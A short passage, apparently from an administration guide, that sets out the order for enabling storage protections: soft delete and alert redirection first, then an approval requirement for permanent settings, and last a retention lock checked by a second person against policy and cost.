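Turning on soft delete and redirecting the alerts come first. This work takes an afternoon, and an administrator can still adjust both settings later. The approval requirement comes next, so that it already covers the permanent settings when someone proposes them. The lock comes last, after a second person has compared the lock period with the retention policy and the storage bill.
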